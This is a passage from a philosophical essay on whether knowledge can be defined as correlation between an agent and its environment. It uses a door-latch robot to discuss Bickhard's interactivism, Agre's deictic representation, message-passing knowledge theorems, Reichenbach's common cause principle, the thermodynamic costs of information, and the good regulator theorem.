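Another reply is that a definition needn't explain where its instances come from. Physicists can define the temperature of a gas through the average kinetic energy of its molecules without explaining that a kitchen is warm because the oven is on. This reply is right. The argument is therefore a reason not to offer a correlational definition of knowledge as an account of how agents come to match their environments, but it isn't a reason to reject the definition.

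But temperature does explain other things. An ice cube melts because the kitchen is warm, whether the oven or the sun warmed the room. If knowledge resembles temperature, it should help explain what agents do or how well they do it, whatever mechanism produced the knowledge.

### Four questions about one latch

"Why does the latch match the door?" can be a request for several different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

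| Question | A possible answer for the latch robot |
|---|---|
| How did the correlation arise? | An engineer pointed a sensor at the door and wired it to the latch. |
| Why does it persist? | The circuit rewrites the bit at every tick, and a technician keeps the lens clean. |
| Why is the latch about the door and not some other correlate? | The designer meant a 1 to indicate an open door. |
| Why does it bear on action? | A wire runs from the latch to the wheel motors. |

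These answers can change separately. If somebody cuts the wire to the motors, the latch no longer affects what the robot does, but the correlation persists for the same reason as before. If the technician quits, dust may eventually end the correlation, no matter how well the engineer set it up.

The definition in situated-automata theory answers none of the four questions. It applies only where a match holds throughout the possible runs, so it presupposes that the correlation persists and does not explain why. It also allows too many answers to what the latch is about. When the latch is at 1, the robot may know that the door is open, that current is flowing in the sensor wire and that light is falling on a certain patch of floor, and nothing in the definition favours the door. Nor does the definition tie knowledge to action, since a robot with no wheels could know just as much.

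### "It turned because it knew"

Suppose the robot is waiting beside the doorway. The latch goes to 1, and the robot turns and drives through. An observer says that it turned because it knew the door was open.

If the robot works by stored sentences, it turned because it had stored open(door) and its program makes it turn when that string is in memory. The string would have had the same effect if it had been false. The truth of the sentence explains why the robot didn't hit anything, not why it turned.

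Under situated-automata theory, the immediate cause of the robot's turn was the latch's value of 1. Whether this value amounted to knowledge depends on whether we count a stuck latch as a real possibility. The robot turns whether or not we count it, so its knowledge can't have caused the turn.

The robot's knowledge helps to explain its success. Suppose a second robot's latch has jammed at 1, and both robots drive forward whenever their latches are at 1. If the door is open half the time, the second robot hits a closed door on half of its attempts, while the first gets through every time because its latch is at 1 only when the door is open. This explanation holds whether a sensor, a motor or a timer keeps the latch and the door matched, so knowledge resembles temperature in this respect.

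Mutual information explains less. It is an average over many runs, so it can't account for a particular turn. It also doesn't determine how often the robot succeeds. A robot with the backwards latch, wired to drive forward at 1, has a full bit of information about the door and hits it every time.

On Dretske's account, a person who hears the knocks opens the door because of a belief, and would have opened it if any knock had produced that belief. Calling the belief knowledge adds that it came from the pattern of knocks that carried the information. That helps explain why the person doesn't keep opening the door to strangers.

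### Bickhard's objection

In *Information and Representation in Autonomous Agents*, the cognitive scientist Mark Bickhard makes the stronger claim that correlation is the wrong sort of thing to give a state content. He argues that content has to specify, *for the system itself*, what its state is supposed to represent. A correspondence with the environment can't do this because the system can't tell from the correspondence alone that it exists or what the state corresponds to.

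Bickhard's *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* gives the example of a frog that flicks out its tongue to catch a fly. A scientist finds that certain patterns of activity in the frog's retina correlate with certain patterns of light. The scientist can observe both and so can say that one encodes the other, but the frog has only the activity. Bickhard argues that if we conclude that the activity represents the light for the frog, we credit the frog with something that only the observer knows. Similarly, the latch robot has a 1 in its memory, but only we can see that the 1 correlates with a door.

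Bickhard adds that a brain state corresponds with far too many things. One that corresponds with a desk also corresponds with activity in the retina, the light between desk and eye, and the desk as it was last week. It even corresponds with the pumping of the oil that went into making the desk, the plants that became the oil, and the fusion in the sun that made the plants grow. A theory of content has to pick out one of these.

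A more elaborate match, such as sameness of structure, doesn't help. Vera and Simon, following Allen Newell, take symbols to represent patterns in the world that have the same structure. Bickhard points out in *Is Cognition an Autonomous Subsystem?* that sameness of structure works in both directions, whereas a table doesn't represent your mental representation of it. Sameness of structure also carries along a chain, but representation doesn't. The label on a map represents the map, and the map represents the territory, but the label doesn't represent the territory, since nobody can find a route by studying it.

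These complaints rest on a general argument about codes. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S and get their content from it. We can define one code in terms of another, and that one in terms of a third, but the series has to end with representations that don't get their content from any others. If those are codes too, we can only say that X represents whatever X represents, which gives X no content. Bickhard concludes that codes can't be the basic form of representation.

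This argument works against any theory on which every representation gets its content from another one. Most correlation theorists instead think that content comes from a relation that involves no prior content, such as a law connecting horses with an animal's internal state H. An observer has to see both the horses and H to describe this relation, but it holds without an observer, just as measles was correlated with fever before there were doctors. It is also unclear why the frog should need to know about the relation. If every state with content had to come with a representation of what it corresponds to, that representation would need another, and so on.

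The problem of too many correlates is harder to answer, although a theorist could try to select one by its history or its use. Neither problem is an objection to situated-automata theory as a tool for designers. The 1989 paper in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's report describes a machine's values as "semantically meaningful to the designer", whereas Bickhard criticizes anyone who takes such a correlation to be a representation for the machine.

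Bickhard's other main complaint is about error. Correlation theories already struggle to allow for false representations, and Bickhard wants a theory to also explain how a system could detect its own mistakes. Suppose you want to check whether your representation of a desk is correct. You can't compare it directly with the desk, because looking again only gives you another representation of the same kind. Sceptics have used versions of this argument for centuries to argue that we know nothing. But animals do learn from their mistakes, which requires that a mistake make some difference inside the animal. Bickhard infers that a theory that doesn't allow a system to detect its own errors must be false.

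For example, if the latch robot's latch sticks at 1 while the door is closed, its one-bit memory holds nothing else to compare with the 1.

### Representing by anticipating

Bickhard's own theory, *interactivism*, starts from the problem of choosing what to do next. On this view, a system represents its surroundings when it indicates that a certain interaction is possible and would lead to a certain internal outcome.

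Suppose the robot also has a bumper and a second bit, which is 1 when the bumper is touching something. Whenever the latch is at 1, the robot sets up an indication that driving forward will end with the bumper bit at 0. The indication implicitly attributes to the surroundings whatever properties would produce that result. If the robot drives forward and the bumper bit goes to 1, the indication was false. A simple circuit can compare the indicated value with the actual one, because both are inside the robot, and change what the robot does next.

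The theory would be circular if indications had to contain representations. Bickhard, in *Robots and Representations*, therefore builds them out of ordinary programming parts: a pointer to the subroutine that would carry out the interaction, and a pointer to a memory location that will hold a 1 if the outcome occurs. The outcomes are internal for the same reason, since a robot that had to anticipate being on the far side of a door would first need to represent the door. Goals needn't be representations either. A mechanism can make an animal start feeding when its blood sugar falls below a threshold without representing the threshold.

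Indications also help a system choose between interactions. A frog that sees a fly may have an indication that flicking its tongue would lead to eating, and a frog that sees the shadow of a hawk may have an indication that it could jump into the water. If it sees both, it can choose the interaction whose outcome currently has the higher priority.

Representing an object takes a whole web of indications. A child can look at a toy block, turn it, chew it or throw it, and each of these possibilities leads to the others, perhaps after some intermediate steps. The web survives when the child puts the block in a toy box or leaves it in another room, but not when somebody burns or crushes it. Bickhard, adapting the psychologist Jean Piaget, proposes that for an infant a block is no more than such a stable web. Bickhard suggests that representing numbers takes a second level of the system, which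 interacts with the first and represents its properties, such as how many times the first level has repeated an action.

Interactivism explains why the latch wired backwards is wrong. Until now we could call it wrong only because we took a 1 to mean "open". If the robot uses a 1 to indicate that driving forward will end without a bump, the latch is wrong because of how the robot works, whatever anyone stipulates. The robot could also discover the error and reverse the connection. A robot that instead drives forward when the backwards latch is at 0 makes no mistake.

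The theory also makes better sense of "it turned because it knew". The indication is part of the process that selects the turn, so the robot turned because it anticipated a clear path. The word "knew" adds at least the claim that the anticipation was correct.

### Does anticipated success rest on correlation?

An anticipation is of little use unless it tends to come true, which suggests that the account still relies on correlation. Bickhard partly agrees. The system has to base its indications on earlier outcomes, and those outcomes have to covary with relevant features of the environment. Setting up anticipations at random, Bickhard writes, "would definitely not do". But Bickhard denies that this covariation is the content of anything.

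The latch example shows that the correlation determines how often the robot is right, but not what it is right or wrong about. Suppose the door is open half the time, the latch is right nine times in ten, and driving forward ends without a bump exactly when the door is open. The robot's indications then come true 90% of the time. If a coin toss replaced the latch, they would come true half the time. With the original latch in a building where the door is open one time in a thousand, they would come true less than 1% of the time. In all three cases the robot indicates that driving forward will end without a bump.

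So interactivism gives an answer to why a state bears on action, and a partial answer to what the state is about. It doesn't explain how the latch came to be correlated with the door or why it stays correlated. A theory of knowledge built on interactivism would still need those explanations, since we wouldn't say that a robot knows the way is clear if its anticipation came from a coin toss.

The answer about content is only partial because the indicated outcome is internal. Suppose the bumper jams and its bit stays at 0. The robot drives into a closed door, its wheels spin, and the outcome it anticipated occurs. By Bickhard's criterion the indication was true, so the robot has no error to detect. The content therefore seems to be something like "the way is clear or the bumper has jammed", which is the disjunction problem again. Bickhard could accept this for simple systems, since their content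 is implicit and doesn't specify which properties of the environment make an indication true. He could then rely on larger webs of indications to narrow the content down. If the robot also anticipated that its wheels would carry it to the next room's radio beacon, it could detect the mistake even with a jammed bumper.

Bickhard also holds that representation is impossible in a passive system, which seems too strong. Suppose a device bolted to the floor does nothing except watch the door and predict its own next reading. It can compare each prediction with the reading that follows and adjust itself when they differ. Its predictions can be true or false, and it can detect the false ones, so it meets the criterion Bickhard uses against correlation theories. Action gives a system more ways to test its anticipations and more reason to have them, but it isn't obviously necessary for having them.

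Finally, we need a reason to call a mismatch an error and not just a difference between two bits. In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2008) bases this reason on function, and function on thermodynamics. According to his *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, functions arise in certain systems that, like living things, are far from equilibrium, and anticipation is one such function. This gives animals a stake in whether their anticipations come true. It is less clear that a robot has such a stake if its owner recharges it regardless of what it does.

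### Agre on representation and activity

Philip Agre, working on artificial intelligence at MIT in the 1980s, also tied representation to action, with more attention to everyday routines. In *Writing and Representation*, Agre (1988) took a person holding a sheet of written instructions as a model. Agre wrote that just positing a correspondence between the name "John" and John is "no help at all", because someone has to do the work of relating a text to a situation.

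Agre once followed written directions that called for the middle branch of a three-way fork on the right. Only two roads were visible, so Agre counted a large driveway as the third and took the wrong road, passing a big hand-painted sign for the correct one. The directions stayed the same throughout, and Agre misread the scenery to make it fit them.

*The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988) proposed that a robot use *deictic representation*, which picks things out by their relation to the agent and their role in what it is doing. The agent has a state that corresponds to the-door-I-am-opening, instead of a symbol for a particular door, such as DOOR-12. The hyphenated name is for the theorist's convenience, and the agent doesn't store it. The state relates to whichever door the agent is opening, so what the agent has learned about one door carries over to the next without any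 reasoning about doors in general.

Agre and David Chapman used this idea in Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees. Pengi keeps track of the-bee-I-am-attacking, and the same circuitry applies if it switches to a different bee. The part that makes decisions consists of logic gates with no memory. Agre admits that this is possible partly because Pengi can always see the whole board.

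The scheme can lead to its own mistakes. Agre describes using a coffee mug to hold down a newspaper on a breezy day. When he picked up the mug to take a sip, the paper began to blow away, because he hadn't connected the mug he was drinking from with the weight holding down the paper.

Agre granted that one could view Pengi as a situated automaton, but objected that a theory of what a machine's states imply about the world isn't a theory of activity. Sensor readings are noisy and compatible with many states of the world, so knowledge in the strict sense is very hard to obtain. The latched bits of a situated automaton together form an internal model of objectively defined facts, which Agre thought an agent could often do without. In Agre's view, recurring patterns of interaction between player and game explain Pengi's skill, and its designers had to understand these patterns before they could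 build it.

Correlation still has a place in this account because, as Agre says, an agent must track the emptiness of its cup at the appropriate times to register that the cup is empty. But the account also helps explain why such correlations last. Agre always put the cup of tea back on its coaster, a little to the left, and so could reliably reach for it while typing. The same routine maintained both the habit of reaching and the cup's position, so the two continued to match.

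In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill generalise this point. They argue that an analysis of an agent's environment should include the conventions and invariants that agents maintain as they act. For example, if a robot always closes the door behind it, a latch inside the robot that is permanently at 0 could be a fairly accurate record of the door whenever the robot is elsewhere. The robot would need no sensor for this, as long as nobody else used the door.

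## Causal routes by which correlations form

A robot that always closes the door behind it can keep a correct record of the door's state without a sensor. If people use the door too, information about its state has to reach the robot. Computer scientists have proved what this requires in systems where information travels only through messages.

### Knowledge that arrives by message

Chandy and Misra (1985), in *How processes learn*, consider a finite set of processes, such as programs on separate computers, that communicate only by sending messages. Each event happens at one process and is a send, a receive or an internal step. A *computation* is a finite sequence of events in which every receive comes after the matching send. The processes share no clock, and a message can take any length of time to arrive.

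Two computations x and y are *isomorphic* with respect to a process p if p goes through exactly the same events in both, however much the other processes' events differ. Chandy and Misra write this as x [p] y, and define knowledge by it:

p knows b at x exactly when b is true at every y such that x [p] y.

This is nearly the definition from situated-automata theory, except that it uses a process's whole history instead of its current internal state, so these processes never forget anything.

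Suppose a door controller D opens a door of its own accord and then reports this to a relay R, which passes the report on to a robot A. There are no other messages. Let b be the fact that the door has opened at least once.

| Latest event | R knows b | A knows b | R knows that A knows b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. D opens the door | no | no | no |
| 2. D sends the report to R | no | no | no |
| 3. R receives it | yes | no | no |
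| 4. R sends it on to A | yes | no | no |
| 5. A receives it | yes | yes | no |

After event 4, nothing has happened at A yet, so A can't tell the actual computation from the empty one, in which the door hasn't opened. A therefore doesn't know that the door has opened. After event 5, every computation that A can't tell from the actual one contains the arrival of the report, and therefore the four events before it. So A knows that the door has opened, and also that R knows it. But R doesn't know that A knows, because R's history is the same after event 5 as after event 4, when the report was still on its way. For R to know that A knows, A would have to send an acknowledgement.

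Chandy and Misra proved that A couldn't have found out about the door in any other way. If q doesn't know b at one point, and p later knows that q knows b, then a chain of messages must have run from q to p in between, perhaps through other processes. D always knows whether it has opened the door, so "A knows b" amounts to "A knows that D knows b", and the theorem applies to A and D.

A can know b only if a chain of messages led from the door's opening to A. Suppose the door opened but no such chain reached A. We can remove from the computation the opening, everything D did afterwards, the receipt of every message D sent after the opening, everything the receivers did from then on, and so on. Each remaining receive still has its send, and each process keeps an initial part of what it did, so the result is a possible computation. A has lost no events, because no chain reached it, so it can't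 distinguish this computation from the original. But the door never opened in this one, so A didn't know b in the original.

Chandy and Misra's proof also covers longer claims such as "A knows that R knows that D knows b", which require a chain that visits D, R and A in that order. They write x [p q] y if some computation is isomorphic to x for p and to y for q, and extend the notation to any number of processes. If the required chain doesn't exist, isomorphisms for A, then R, then D lead from the later computation back to the earlier one. After the first step, R still knows that D knows b. After the second, D still knows b. The third step implies that D knew b at the earlier point, which contradicts the assumption that it didn't.

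A mirror-image theorem covers the loss of knowledge. If A knows that D is in some condition, D can't leave that condition until a chain of messages from A has reached it. *What Agents Know*, a teaching page by Chandy, illustrates this with an exercise about a friend with whom you communicate only by messages. If you know that your friend is wearing a cap, your friend can't take it off before hearing from you. This severely limits what an agent can know about anything that changes freely. Under the theorem, a robot can know that a door has opened, but it can never know that the door is open now if the door can close without a message from the robot.

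### Learning from silence

These results depend on the absence of clocks and time limits. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (Ben-Zvi, 2011) gives an example in which Alice can't safely cash a cheque until Charlie has paid money into his account. Susan, who works at the bank, sends Alice a message every day until she hears of the deposit. She hears two days after Charlie makes it, and stops. Her messages take at most five days, so on the seventh day Alice can tell from the missing message that Susan sent nothing on the second, and therefore that Charlie has made the deposit.

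Leslie Lamport called such an absence a "null message". Goren and Moses (2018) emphasize in *Silence* that the receiver learns from it only if a message would have come in other circumstances. Their proof that silence can give knowledge compares runs as before. In every run that Alice can't distinguish from the actual one, she also receives nothing from Susan for that day. Since delivery is reliable, Susan sent nothing. Under the agreed procedure, she would have sent something unless she knew of the deposit, so she knew of it.

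If Susan might fall ill, her silence shows only that she has heard of the deposit or is ill. Goren and Moses show that certainty is still possible if at most f senders can fail. When f + 1 senders would each have sent a message had the deposit not been made, silence from all of them proves that it was made. So two clerks are enough if at most one can fall ill.

Silence is still a causal route, since Susan's stopping depends on Charlie's payment. In *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication*, Ben-Zvi and Moses report a theorem that knowledge of a remote event requires a chain whose links are messages or null messages. The theorem is limited to nondeterministic events, which were not guaranteed in advance, and would be false without that limit. For example, Alice may know at 10 pm that Bob is in bed because he always goes to sleep by 9:30, even if nothing passes between them that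 evening.

### Maps, thermometers and thermostats

Most correlations between agents and their environments depend on light, heat and pressure rather than on messages. Wentworth (2019), in *Cartographic Processes*, uses the title phrase for any causal process that produces a map from a territory. For example, a street map of New York forms when people and equipment take in data from the streets and turn it into lines on paper. On Wentworth's account, the map matches the streets if some class of questions about the streets, such as which ones connect, can be translated into questions about the map whose answers reliably predict the real ones. The process can also happen without people. In a digital thermometer, the territory is the motion of the air molecules, the map is the display, and the circuitry between them carries out the process.

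In a comment, Wentworth adds that two physical things can have mutual information only if there is some kind of causal connection between them. He takes the idea from Yudkowsky, whose argument about warm water and ice cubes also persuaded Flint that knowledge requires information. Another of Wentworth's posts, *The Missing Math of Map-Making*, discusses a case in which the connection is broken. One of two boxes contains a diamond, and a clever arguer offers to argue for whichever box's owner bids more. Box B's owner wins, so the arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page and fills the space above with evidence. The conclusion depends on the bids, and no amount of good argument above it will make it more likely to be true. (If the owners knew what was in their boxes, the bids might carry some information about the diamond, but then the chain would run through the owners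 and not through the arguments.)

The influence can also run from the agent to the environment. Unlike a thermometer, whose display follows the room's temperature, a thermostat brings the room to the temperature it is set to. If someone changes the setting from 18 to 22 degrees, the heater warms the air until it matches. Wentworth describes the thermostat as a map-making process in which the setting is the territory and the air is the map. Influences run back and forth between the air, the sensor and the heater, but the overall effect is as if a single arrow ran from the setting to the temperature.

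The latch robot could have a sensor that sets the latch according to the door's position, a motor that moves the door according to the latch, or a timer that operates both. If the latch changes when someone moves the door by hand, as the visitor did earlier, the robot has the sensor. Otherwise, flipping the latch by hand distinguishes the motor from the timer, because the door will respond only if there is a motor.

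| Connection | Someone moves the door by hand | Someone flips the latch by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor on the door sets the latch | the latch follows | the door stays put |
| The latch drives the door's motor | the latch stays put | the door follows |
| A timer operates both | the latch stays put | the door stays put |

Control can hide correlations as well as create them. Suppose a house's owner never touches the thermostat, and a perfect controller keeps the air at exactly 20 degrees. The setting never varies, so it carries no information about the temperature. The indoor temperature likewise carries no information about the weather, even though cold air outside constantly cools the walls. The heater's fuel consumption carries that information instead. The next section discusses theorems about regulators, which concern how much information a good controller must carry.

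### Correlations without contact

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a principle that covers all three of the latch's arrangements. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains, it applies to events A and B that occur together more often than chance would allow, so that p(A and B) > p(A) p(B). According to the principle, either one of the two causes the other, or some earlier event C causes both and makes them independent once we take it into account:

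p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) p(B | C),

and similarly if C doesn't happen. Reichenbach said that C then *screens off* A from B.

His example was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. Suppose their restaurant serves tainted food on one night in ten. Tainted food makes each actor ill with probability 0.8, and on other nights each is ill with probability 0.1. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but the actual figure is 7.3%. For someone who already knows whether the food was tainted that night, one actor's illness gives no further information about the other's. The principle concerns the overall pattern and not any particular night, since there is still a 12% chance that the food was fine when both actors are ill.

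Lucky matches only seem to be exceptions. A latch that takes a random value at every tick has a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing with the door ten times in a row. If a factory makes a thousand of these latches, the chance that at least one does so is about 62%. But that latch isn't correlated with the door in the sense that matters here, because it would have disagreed in other runs and will almost certainly disagree at least once in the next ten ticks.

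Elliott Sober, in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001), argued that any two independent quantities that both keep rising will be correlated, even though neither affects the other and they have no common cause. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries. San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* quotes a passage in which Sober writes that we don't feel driven to explain this by a common cause. In a simple version of the example, both quantities are "low" for the first hundred years of a 200-year period and "high" for the second hundred. In a year picked at random, each is high with probability ½. The probability that both are high is also ½, whereas it would be ¼ if they were independent. Knowing whether bread prices are high therefore gives one full bit of information about the sea level in Venice.

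One reply is that this isn't a correlation between probabilities. Next year's sea level will be close to this year's, so the yearly levels aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution, and their frequencies don't estimate any probability. But an actor who is ill today is also more likely to be ill tomorrow, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this defence may exclude the theatre troupe and many of the other cases that made the principle attractive.

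The dispute is easier to handle if we think about many possible histories, or runs. Suppose the sea level and the price of bread rise in every run, at rates that vary independently from one run to another. If we compare the runs on a single date, we can't infer anything about the sea level from an unusually high bread price. The two are correlated only if the date varies too, as it does when we pick a moment at random from the possible runs. Holding the date fixed removes the correlation, just as holding the tainted food fixed does, even though the date isn't a cause of anything.

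So a trend can give an agent information without causal contact. If a robot's battery terminals corrode steadily while the hinges of a distant door work loose, the corrosion carries information about the hinges. Under situated-automata theory, the robot knows that the hinges are loose, provided that in every run they loosen before the corrosion reaches its present level. Ben-Zvi and Moses's restriction to nondeterministic events excludes this case, as it does the similar case of Bob's bedtime. Wentworth's claim needs a similar restriction, since causal contact is necessary only for information about facts that the date and the general course of events don't determine.

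Conservation laws produce another kind of exception to Reichenbach's principle. Suppose a 2 kg brick falls and breaks in two, and pure chance determines where it splits. If one piece weighs 1.2 kg, the other must weigh 0.8 kg, so each weight carries complete information about the other. Nothing before the break determined either weight, so nothing earlier screens one off from the other. Classical physics has no such processes, but quantum mechanics does on some interpretations. Wentworth's looser claim still holds in this example, because the pieces are causally connected through the brick they came from.

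### What a correlation costs

Physics also puts a price on correlations. Leo Szilard imagined an engine that consists of a single molecule in a box at temperature T. Someone slides a partition into the middle of the box, finds out which side the molecule is on, and lets it push the partition towards the empty side. The space available to the molecule doubles, and the work it does is

∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2,

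where the integral runs from half the box's volume to all of it and k is Boltzmann's constant. The molecule then takes in heat from its surroundings, and the cycle can begin again. If it cost nothing to obtain the bit and later dispose of it, the engine could run forever on the warmth of the room, contrary to the second law of thermodynamics.

Szilard thought the missing cost lay in measurement. In 1961 Rolf Landauer put it in erasure. To reset a memory is to take it from either of two states, 0 or 1, to a single one. But in a closed system the microscopic laws of physics never take two different states to the same state, so the difference has to go somewhere else. It goes into the surroundings, as heat of at least kT ln 2. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, that is

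1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

If a latch erased and rewrote its bit a billion times a second, this minimum would come to about 3 trillionths of a watt.

Physicists still disagree about whether the unavoidable dissipation comes from measurement or erasure. *Temperature as Joules per Bit* (2024) sides with Landauer, who attributed it to erasure, but notes that dissipation in erasure doesn't by itself rule out dissipation in measurement. According to *The Minimal Work Cost of Information Processing* (2012), copying a result into a blank memory need not take any work, but blanking the memory does. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) takes the opposite side. *Information erasure without an energy cost* (2010) goes further and puts the minimum energy needed for erasure at zero.

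*Information Thermodynamics* (2011) explains that, in the standard case, mutual information sets a minimum only for the combined work of measurement and erasure. For a latch with 0.53 bits about a door, that minimum is 0.53 × kT ln 2, or about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules each time it takes a reading and clears it. The minimum is the same whether the latch is wired to the wheels or connected to nothing.

### The cost of remembering what doesn't help

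A later result does distinguish between kinds of stored information. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, study a system in a heat bath while a changing signal from the environment does work on it. The system's *memory*, I_mem, is the mutual information between its present state and the present signal. Its *predictive power*, I_pred, is the mutual information between its present state and the next signal. Still and colleagues prove that the average work wasted when the signal changes is

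W_diss = kT (I_mem − I_pred),

if we measure information in natural units, of which one bit contains ln 2. They call the difference in brackets "useless nostalgia".

Suppose a microscopic latch has two states, one for each position of a door, and settles into the matching state nine times in ten. The door is open half the time and changes position at one tick in ten. Just before each tick, the latch carries 0.53 bits about the door's present position. It will match the next position with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so it carries 0.32 bits about the next position. The remaining 0.21 bits are nostalgia, and waste about 6 × 10⁻²² joules per tick. All 0.53 bits would be nostalgia if the door took a random position at every tick, and none would be if the door never moved.

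The latch wastes a little more energy as it resettles after the door moves. In this example the total waste is about 7 × 10⁻²² joules per tick, most of it from nostalgia. In general, nostalgia sets a minimum for the total waste. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found in simple models that the total reaches this minimum when the signal changes extremely slowly.

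These amounts of energy are tiny for a robot but not for a cell. Still and colleagues give the energy from one molecule of ATP, the fuel of living cells, as about 0.5 electronvolts, enough to erase about 28 bits at room temperature. They conclude that any system that keeps a memory of its environment, even a single molecule, must be predictive if it is to waste as little energy as possible.

The proof assumes that the system starts in equilibrium with a bath at constant temperature and that its next state depends only on its present state and the current signal. It also assumes that the system has no effect on the signal. This excludes thermostats and robots that open doors, so the result doesn't cover most of what agents do. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) points out that the system's free energy must also fall as it settles.

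Still and colleagues show what efficiency requires of a system that needs a memory for some other purpose. Their result does not give a reason for memory to form, since a latch jammed at 1 has no memory, and so has no nostalgia and wastes nothing in this way. Prediction and efficiency also do not always go together. In the model of a cell's receptors in *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013), the receptors predict best when they respond about as fast as the signal changes, and at that speed they dissipate heavily. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) considers the bound alongside a proposal that, other things being equal, driven matter is more likely to end up in states whose history involved reliable dissipation of work. If so, physics alone may not favour efficient predictors.

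### Why this match and not another

The latch's state matches the door's because light from the door reaches a sensor, which sets the latch. But light from a scene reaches a camera's case as well as its lens, so the case has just as good a causal route to the facts.

Chandy and Misra's theorem has the same limitation, because it gives only a necessary condition. Suppose D sends R the message "the lift needs oil" whether or not the door has opened, and R passes it on to A. A chain of messages runs from D to A, but A has learned nothing about the door. What A can learn depends on D's rules for when to send each message, which the theorem takes as given.

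*The Missing Math of Map-Making* considers a case in which Google photographs the streets of New York and makes a street map from the pictures. Nearly all the information in the photographs is lost. The billboards were as visible to the cameras as the junctions were, but only the junctions appear on the map, and a commenter remarked that an advertising executive might have preferred the billboards. Wentworth replied to another commenter that the intention to summarize and the accuracy of the predictions are together "basically the whole story", and that he wanted a theory of both at once. The causal process determines how accurate the map is, but the map shows junctions rather than billboards because of the mapmaker's purpose.

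## Theorems that competent agents must model their environment

A causal route can bring the same information to a robot's sensor and to its casing, so it doesn't explain why the states an agent uses are the ones that match its environment. A popular idea is that an agent needs this match to succeed. On this view, a robot that keeps getting through a doorway must somehow take account of the door, and an agent that does well in a complicated environment must contain a model of it. Several researchers have tried to prove this. Their theorems use different definitions of success, and the definitions of a model vary even more.

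### Conant and Ashby's regulator

The best-known attempt to prove that competent agents must model their environment comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded from their theorem that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment, since a brain regulates the conditions for its owner's survival.

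In their set-up, an outcome depends on what a regulator does and what the rest of the system does. For example, whether a shot hits depends on the hunter's aim and the pheasant's flight. Regulation is successful when outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy.

Suppose a robot controls a heater in a room whose door is open half the time. The room is comfortable if the heater is on while the door is open or off while it is closed, and cold if the heater is off while the door is open. The robot always switches the heater off when the door is closed, but when the door is open it switches the heater on only 90% of the time. The room is then comfortable 95% of the time and cold 5% of the time, which gives an entropy of about 0.29 bits. If the robot always switched the heater on when the door was open, the entropy would be zero.

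Conant and Ashby's proof generalises this. Suppose that in some state of the system, the regulator's actions sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. Shifting a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one makes the distribution more uneven, which always lowers its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator ever takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. If there are several such actions, we can keep one and drop the rest without changing any outcome, which leaves a regulator whose action is a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator, and they count it as a model of the system because the system's states map onto its actions.

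This is a much weaker result than the title claims. Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators aren't models in this sense, though they call them "unnecessarily complex". For example, a robot with two identical heaters could toss a coin to choose which one to switch on and keep the room just as comfortable.

A function can also ignore its input. If the door made no difference to the temperature, a robot that never touched the heater would be optimal, and its constant inaction would count as a model of the door. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and denies that a deterministic policy is meaningful evidence of a model. The theorem also assumes that the regulator's action can depend on the exact state of the system, but it doesn't require the regulator to store or predict anything.

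Low entropy isn't always good, either. In the discussion of Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), a commenter imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights the garbage succeeds only some of the time, so the outcome varies. One that does nothing gets garbage every time, so it counts as a "good regulator". Another commenter replied that "good" here means only good at keeping the outcome regular. Wentworth pointed out that defining a suitable outcome variable turns maximising expected utility into minimising entropy, but conceded that the 1970 proof doesn't work with this construction. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

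### A memory between seeing and acting

Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a memory. The regulator stores something about an observation, then loses access to the observation. Later it receives a second input that determines which task it faces, and it has to act using only that input and its memory.

Suppose a robot sees in the morning whether a door is open and whether a lamp is on. In the evening, someone may order it to fetch a parcel from the next room, which requires knowing about the door, or to bring a torch if the lamp is off. One bit of memory is enough if only the parcel order can come, but if either order may come, the robot has to distinguish all four combinations of door and lamp.

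If the sensors are unreliable, the memory has to preserve probabilities. One morning's observations might make it 90% likely that the door will be open that evening, and another's only 60%. For some orders, trying the door is worthwhile only if the probability is above 75%. Given such an order, a robot that stored the same thing on both mornings would choose wrongly on one of the evenings.

The general argument assumes that for any two different probability distributions over the system's state, some possible task calls for different actions. An optimal memory must therefore distinguish the two distributions. But if two observations lead to the same distribution, the robot can store the same thing after both and lose nothing. The smallest optimal memory therefore corresponds one-to-one to the distribution over the system's state given the observation. In Wentworth's terms, an information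 bottleneck can force the use of a model.

This is a much better result than the original. It concerns an internal state, and it excludes a constant response whenever the tasks are varied enough. It also excludes Flint's camera, which carries all the information in its recordings but stores far more than any task requires. The result requires a perfect agent, minimal memory, and tasks varied enough to make every difference in probability matter. A commenter expected trained neural networks to meet the last condition only partly, and so to store whatever information had mattered in training so far. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops another of the original assumptions, that the system and the regulator together fully determine the outcome.

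### A running total that matches a draught

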